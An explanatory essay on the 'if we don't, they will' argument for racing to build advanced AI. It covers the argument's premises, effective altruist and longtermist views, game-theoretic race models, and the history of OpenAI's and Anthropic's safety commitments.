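# "If we don't, they will": game-theoretic reasoning about the AI race and deterrence in effective altruist and longtermist circles

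## What does the argument "if we don't, they will" claim?

The race argument holds that if we don't build advanced artificial intelligence, they will, and that would be worse, so we should build it. Company founders and government officials use it, and so do researchers who fear the technology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a version of it in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Askell and Carlsmith write there that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

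"It" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability that building superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control. Nobody can measure it, so the figures people give are judgements. In a 2023 TIME article, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts described a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" results from high-level machine intelligence. The race argument matters most to people who hold views like these, because those who think AI is harmless have little need for it.

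### The five premises

The conclusion depends on several claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Somebody will build the technology soon, whatever we do.
2. It matters greatly who builds it first.
3. We would build it more safely, or use it better, than the rival would.
4. Our restraint would not make the rival hold back.
5. Our taking part does not make the race much worse.

Premise 1 applies the old idea that people end up doing whatever technology makes possible, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites as "Gabor's Law". Practical Ethics' *‘But it will happen anyway’* (2009) treats the inevitability of technical progress as a doubtful empirical claim. The argument also depends on the word "soon", because the prospect of a rival succeeding in thirty years is a poor reason to finish in three.

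Premise 2 usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who criticise this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it as the claim that AGI would automate most or all labour, that large numbers of AGI systems would speed up economic and technical progress, and that this superiority would turn into military superiority. They note that without such an advantage, losing would be far less frightening, because the losers could catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* raises a different doubt, that even a harsh ruler might have little reason for harshness. Rulers imprison people because they fear revolt, and nobody could revolt against the master of a superintelligence. This is a guess about the psychology of an all-powerful winner, and it doesn't cover accidents,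 since a rival who lost control of the system would do the same damage whatever the rival's intentions.

Premise 3 turns a selfish case for racing into a moral one. A government that cares only about its own security can race even if it doesn't believe it is more careful than its opponent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an impartial case also requires that the racing actor's victory would be much better for the world.

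Premises 4 and 5 concern the effect of one's own conduct on other people's. One can be true and the other false, since a rival might ignore a company's decision to stop and still speed up in response to its product launches. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is pessimistic on premise 4. One laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mostly change which laboratory leads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an actor that refrains makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because its racing would persuade them that they must race too. The two positions are partly about different actors, and a superpower's restraint gives a rival superpower far more reason to relax than one company's restraint gives its competitors.

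### Who "they" are

"They" may be a rival company, a less careful laboratory or China, and the argument's strength changes with the answer.

Premise 1 is most secure when the rivals are companies. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* observes that if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue. But premise 2 is weakest in this case. Grace remarked in TIME that it may not matter much to most people if Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. A national government could bind all its domestic companies at once, so "whatever we do" holds here only if "we" cannot legislate.

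When "they" are a less careful laboratory, the argument depends mostly on premise 3. Anthropic warns that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe. This version requires a real difference in care, not a claim about anyone's politics, and a developer is badly placed to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. Grace's analogy is a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice under everybody, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully. That person may be right about Bob and still fall through the ice if careful sprinting is only slightly safer than careless sprinting.

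Premise 2 looks strongest when the rival is China, since an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might entrench its rule permanently. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. But premises 1 and 4 then become claims about a foreign government, namely that it would reach superintelligence soon even if American developers slowed, and that it would not slow in return. Chinese experts in Qi's article interpreted both the American calls to slow down and the refusals to stop as attempts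 to contain China, which suggests how hard it may be to convince a rival that restraint is sincere. Premise 3 also depends on whether the winner can control superintelligence. If it can, a democracy might well use the technology better than a dictatorship would, but if neither can control it, the winner's politics make no difference.

Speakers often switch between these versions without saying so. An advocate who supports premise 1 by citing rival companies and premise 2 by citing Beijing has combined parts of two different arguments.

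### Effective altruists and longtermists

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. They look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. Some therefore buy malaria nets, and others work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even once those systems equal or surpass people. Members helped start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so whether to work inside a frontier developer has been a practical question for them.

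Effective altruists already used similar reasoning about careers. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) argued that a person's impact is the difference between what they do in a job and what their replacement would have done. In his example, Sophie could earn a high salary at a petrochemical company and give much of it away. If she refuses the job, somebody else will take it, so she harms others only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. MacAskill did not extend this to "reprehensible" work such as that of a hit man. A year later, in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd (2015) withdrew some of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' support for the idea, because a skilled job that one person turns down often stays empty. The parallel with AI is also imperfect, which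 matters for premise 5, because Sophie would fill an existing post, whereas the founders of a new AI company add a competitor.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The case for it rests on the number of people who may yet live. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's argument for a strong form of the view starts from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century. Ten million such centuries would contain 10¹⁷ lives, so the expected number is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill then include the chance of settling space or creating digital minds, and put any reasonable estimate at 10²⁴ or more.

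Numbers of this size make very small probabilities important. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and holds that on many theories of value even small reductions in them are enormously valuable. Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe above 10¹⁶ lives, in a passage that Thorstad quotes at the start of a critique, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. On that estimate, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth at least a hundred million lives (10⁸).

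Critics have disputed both the calculations and the conclusion. A post on the Oxford Uehiro blog models a world that faces an extinction risk *r* in every century. If each century is worth *v*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv/r*, which can never exceed *v/r*. At a risk of 20% per century, the maximum is five times the value of one century, which is large but far below 10¹⁶ lives. This objection applies most strongly to people with a high P(doom), unless they think the danger will fall steeply once humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts strong longtermism but argues that many other interventions rival reducing existential risk in expected value.

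The astronomical numbers can count for or against the race argument. If a careful developer lowers P(doom) by a hundredth of a percentage point, that does far more good than almost any other good deed, but the same developer would do just as much harm by hurrying everyone along and raising P(doom) by that amount. Longtermism therefore makes premises 3 and 5 more important but doesn't establish whether either is true.

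### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values a result. A dominant strategy is a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice.

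The three games below use the same four numbers in different places. Each player either cooperates or defects, and each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The standard example is two countries deciding whether to arm.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
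|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a two-player game to show how advocates of racing see the pace of AI development, though they themselves reject this view. If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same payoffs apply to B, so defection is the dominant strategy for both players and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

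In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter acting alone can catch only hares, and catches more if nobody else is hunting them.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice is dominant here, and there are two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice: both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. A's best choice depends on how far A trusts B. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A gets 4*p* on average by cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2 by defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two hunters who both want the stag can still end up hunting hares because they don't trust each other.

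Deadlock is a game in which a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. For example, two countries might each want a weapon to use against a third party, and so prefer that both have it than that neither does.

| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Defection is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but now neither player regrets the outcome.

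The role of a treaty depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it needs penalties. A fine of 3 on every defector would cut the payoff for defecting alone from 4 to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to −1, which would make cooperation dominant. In the stag hunt, the players need only good evidence that the other side is complying, and in deadlock they have no reason to sign.

The dominance argument also assumes premise 4, because it compares A's payoffs while holding B's choice fixed. If B would copy whatever A did, the two would always act alike, and A in a prisoner's dilemma would be choosing between payoffs of 3 and 2.

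In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe and provoke a response. Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening to make it fail or to inflict harm that outweighs its benefits.

### One actor, or every actor

The race argument can be assessed for a single actor, who takes everyone else's behaviour as given and asks what to do next. Even for that actor, the fact that others are hurrying is weak evidence that hurrying is worthwhile. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns nothing about what is in its own horse by watching its neighbours pull theirs.

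If every actor accepts the argument, premise 3 cannot be true for all of them. Of five developers who each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. Premises 1 and 4 start to come true because people believe them. Each actor builds because it expects the others to, and its building gives the others reason to expect the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. People may also accept greater risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

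An actor can therefore reason correctly from what the others are doing and still help produce a result that all of them would rather have avoided. Askell and Carlsmith come close to conceding this about Anthropic's position. They write that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe the company's strategy as a bet that it is better to take part than to abstain.

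## How has this argument guided the people who build AI?

### OpenAI and Google

The bet that Askell and Carlsmith describe is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI that December. The emails became public years later, when Musk sued Altman and OpenAI.

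Altman's case rested mainly on premise 1, that somebody will build the technology whatever we do, although he did not say how soon. He assumed premise 2, that it matters who is first, without explaining why it would be bad for Google to be first. In June he came closer to premise 3, writing that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the safest future seemed to be one in which AI was spread among individuals. Neither man asked in these first emails whether a new laboratory would make Google hurry.

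Musk cared most about premise 2. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in February 2016 Musk told a co-founder, Greg Brockman, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The rivalry had affected spending since OpenAI's launch day, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the staff large counteroffers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk later wanted to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes his argument that even Tesla had only a small chance of being "a counterweight to Google", but that the chance "just isn't zero".

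Within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the released emails warned Musk that the company's plan to publish its research might increase the danger. The correspondent also sent him an essay from Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, summarised the argument that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. This was an early dispute about premise 5, that our taking part does not make the race much worse.

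### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its main funders were Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had proposed in 2015 as one of five people to govern the new laboratory. Under the grant, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

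Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the decision to fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and only a little from the money. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations outside academia and government working towards transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It also thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research.

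Open Philanthropy did not claim, as Altman had in his email, that OpenAI had to beat Google. It assumed premise 1, since OpenAI would go on building with or without the grant, and relied on a modified premise 3, that the developer would be safer with Karnofsky involved. The write-up does not discuss whether $30 million might speed up the race. It does disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

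Some people in the same circles thought the grant was a mistake. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, complained that Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever to buy a board seat. He suspected that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence. He argued that OpenAI presented this work as a route to safe superintelligence and so drew attention and money away from groups that studied the problem directly, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

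### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stages of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be settled in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

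In the clause, OpenAI accepted that another developer might be the careful one, which few statements of premise 3 allow for. But the clause covered only rivals that OpenAI judged to share its values, and it gave no reason to slow down for anyone else. The charter also stated that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 statement of strategy, still cited the clause as evidence that OpenAI's structure gave it good incentives.

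Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a new list of principles on 26 April, eight years after the charter, and neither repeated the clause nor withdrew it. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods in which it would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Desmarais also quoted a blog post from the same month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Altman proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. The concern is still who controls AI, as in 2015, but the charter's promise to help another project win doesn't obviously fit this proposal.

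### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. They feared that OpenAI's approach was unsafe, and their new company would build the same kind of technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on existential risk, led the first round of investment, and Moskovitz also invested.

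In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls reasoning that the size of the risk from AI depended on how developers trained, tested and restrained their systems, and was not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this mattered enormously in a world with many capable developers. He concluded that a careful company could lower the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", partly by starting what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices. He adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

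Amodei wrote this more than five years after the event, as the head of a company whose existence it justifies, but his account fits Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023. The company argued there that some safety problems appear only in large models, so an organisation that puts safety first needs access to the most capable ones. It also acknowledged a trade-off, since safety-minded research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for research instead of releasing it, and begun to deploy it once the gap with the public state of the art had narrowed.

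Anthropic's founding relied mainly on premise 3, with premise 1 as a background assumption. Premise 5 also mattered more than it did at OpenAI. The founders acknowledged that a new competitor might accelerate the field, and Amodei still calls this "a real tension".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) issued a Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 19 September 2023, that said when it would stop scaling up its models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

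Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities every three months, and whenever effective compute (roughly, a model's computing power, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests would be set to trigger early, to leave a safety margin. If a model triggered them before the matching security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It committed to pause or delay "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

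The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed rivals in two passages. In a footnote, Anthropic refused to measure its models against other companies' models, writing that if those posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The other passage allowed for an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments and making its case in public as far as possible. The policy therefore included the race argument from the start, but only as an exception for the worst case. The October 2024 edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

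Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional commitment. The company attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It separated the safeguards it planned to adopt whatever others did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide recommendations.

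An appendix made the remaining promises to delay depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has catastrophic risk contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
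| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the case the race argument is about. On 2 April Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and called the change mostly a clarification. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. That leaves the choice to Anthropic, whereas the 2023 text specified a trigger.

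Besides competition, Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for more capable models alone. But an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

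Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and had by then married Daniela Amodei. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that the old policy seemed to require protecting models from theft by state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no plausible way to do this without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. He opposed such a pause chiefly because of premise 4, that our restraint would not make the rival hold back. He believed some companies not far behind the frontier would see a unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". He also wrote that, because declaring a model dangerous would have forced a costly pause, the old promise created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it was not.

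Karnofsky maintained that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 emergency clause was much narrower, and people who followed the company closely had understood the policy differently. On LessWrong, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A third commenter was astonished that so few replies mentioned how much money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

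### From companies to countries

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to states in a long series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He had done research at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and worked for the Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He then joined OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, but the company dismissed him in April 2024.

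Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He argued that automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In a race with China, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets far better, and he expected the government to take over the effort with its own project. He took the alignment problem seriously and treated it as another reason to be ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety, which he thought would be impossible in a close race.

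Premise 2 matters most in this version. Altman had worried about a company with too much power, whereas Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship could dominate the world by force. Premise 3 also changed, from a claim about which laboratory is more careful to one about which political system should hold the technology. Amodei also uses this version when he argues against halting AI development.

### The case for slowing down

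Others who feared AI as much, or more, drew the opposite conclusion. In December 2022 Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI", an essay addressed largely to her own community. She pointed out that people can respond to a machine that might destroy humanity by building a safer one first, or by trying to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one, at least while the danger remains unclear. People worried about AI had put great effort into the first response and had often dismissed the second with little examination.

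Grace mainly disputed premise 1. She listed technologies that societies had slowed or abandoned despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, geoengineering and several kinds of genetic research. She also disputed premise 4, arguing that rivals might be open to persuasion because building a machine likely to kill its makers is not in any company's or country's interest. She thought it strange to expect that people could build a safe superintelligence but could not talk a modest number of researchers out of building a dangerous one.

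The disagreement became practical in 2023, when governments began to consider regulation. One side wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and should slow immediately. The other preferred conditional promises like those in Anthropic's first policy, with tests to show when the conditions applied. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion who had favored the immediate slowdown guessed that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety moved to the conditional plan. Another participant thought this overstated the shift, because many people had kept working on technical ways to reduce the risk.

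Some opposition to slowing down had little to do with rivals. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had "made little sense" to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He had since changed his mind about the pace, arguing that researchers could learn this from newer models and that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

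## Why would rivals cut safety when none of them wants a disaster?

When Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, it blamed a collective action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace for everyone, even though nobody wants a catastrophe. More than a decade earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had explained how this could happen. It models a race between teams to build the first AI. None of the teams prefers a disaster to losing, yet in some versions of the race a disaster is the most likely outcome.

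### The 2013 model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

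The value of μ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ widely in capability, so the one point a team gains by dropping every precaution seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the other takes full ones.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's success. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore expresses premise 2, that it matters greatly who builds the technology first, as a number. The model has no counterpart to premise 3, because the teams differ in capability but not in how much they care about safety.

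Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team has the same information, all of them choose the same *s* in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that *s*, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

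- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own victory is worth *s* to it, which is the probability that its AI works, while a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The team loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

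*s* = μ/(*en*) when μ is below *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount for any number of teams, *n*. But the expected loss shrinks as *n* grows, because each team is less likely to win, and its own carelessness harms it only if it wins.

With two teams and *e* = 1, the formula becomes *s* = μ/2. At μ = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its wins avoid disaster. If both had taken full precautions, each would have got 0.5. But a team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 59.5%, and its payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and the cuts continue until both reach 0.5.

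At μ = 2 the same cut would raise the chance of winning only to about 55%. The payoff would fall to 0.49, so neither team makes the cut, and the risk is zero. These teams are more careful than those at μ = 1 because cutting safety improves their chance of winning less, not because they are kinder or wiser.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). The table shows the probability of disaster in four cases.

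| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at *e* = 1, this is *x*/2. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, so it worries little about the risk it would create by winning, and it cuts safety deeply to improve its chances. Stronger teams know that weak rivals will do this, so they cut their own precautions to stay ahead. At μ = 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety of 0.5, the level every team would have chosen without knowing its own capability, and all other teams choose less.

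With public information, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. At *e* = 1, a leader 0.3 ahead can choose 30% safety, and one 0.05 ahead can choose only 5%. Two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 are on average a third apart, so the risk at μ = 1 is two thirds.

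Ignorant teams cannot react to a close race in this way because they don't know it is close. Ignorance is the safest of the three conditions throughout the model. Armstrong and colleagues call this result an example of an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from people learning something true. Public information is more dangerous than private information for some parameter values, such as *e* = 1 and μ = 2, but less dangerous for others, such as *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1.

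### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team gains less by denying a rival victory. In the two-team race at μ = 1, halving *e* cuts the risk from 50% to zero when the teams have no information, and from 67% to 42% when they have full information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

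However, goodwill does not always remove the danger. If *e* approaches zero in their formula for private information, the risk for two teams at μ = 1 falls only to 33%. The teams' scores are then so close that even a very small cut in safety greatly changes the odds of winning.

On this scale, a disaster is worth 0, one's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success lies somewhere between them. Someone who accepts longtermist estimates of how bad extinction would be should rate almost any surviving civilisation close to 1, which means an enmity close to zero. They could consistently hold a high enmity only if they believed that a rival's victory would itself ruin most of the future, for instance through a permanent dictatorship. Without that belief, even a strong dislike of Google or Beijing is small on this scale.

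More teams usually mean more risk. Going from two teams to five at *e* = 1 and μ = 2 raises the risk from zero to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with public information. Private information can reverse the effect when μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, though the risk in these races is low even with two teams.

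### What the 2013 model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the race ends immediately. Real developers train one system after another and can become more careful if an early one frightens them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that a static race also leaves no room for rivals to watch and respond to each other, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at every moment.

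In the model, the teams never learn how to make the technology safer. Its payoffs cover only the teams, so a disaster that killed billions of people would count for no more than one that destroyed only the teams. Every team is also in the race from the start, so the model leaves out the choice of whether to build the technology.

The teams in the model also cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an agreement to share the winnings. Sharing makes losing less painful and winning less lucrative, so a team has less reason to cut safety to finish first, provided it trusts the winner to pay.

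#### Laggards who can still win

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time and learning. Two states gain technical knowledge over many periods, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it chooses between a more powerful version and a safer one.

In the 2013 model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when information is public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that this depends on how hostile the two states are and how far behind the laggard is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky AI system because that is its only chance of winning, and the danger falls once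 it draws level. They compare this to runners near the finish. Those far behind give up, those neck and neck may not dare to cheat, and those slightly behind know they can win only by taking a short cut.

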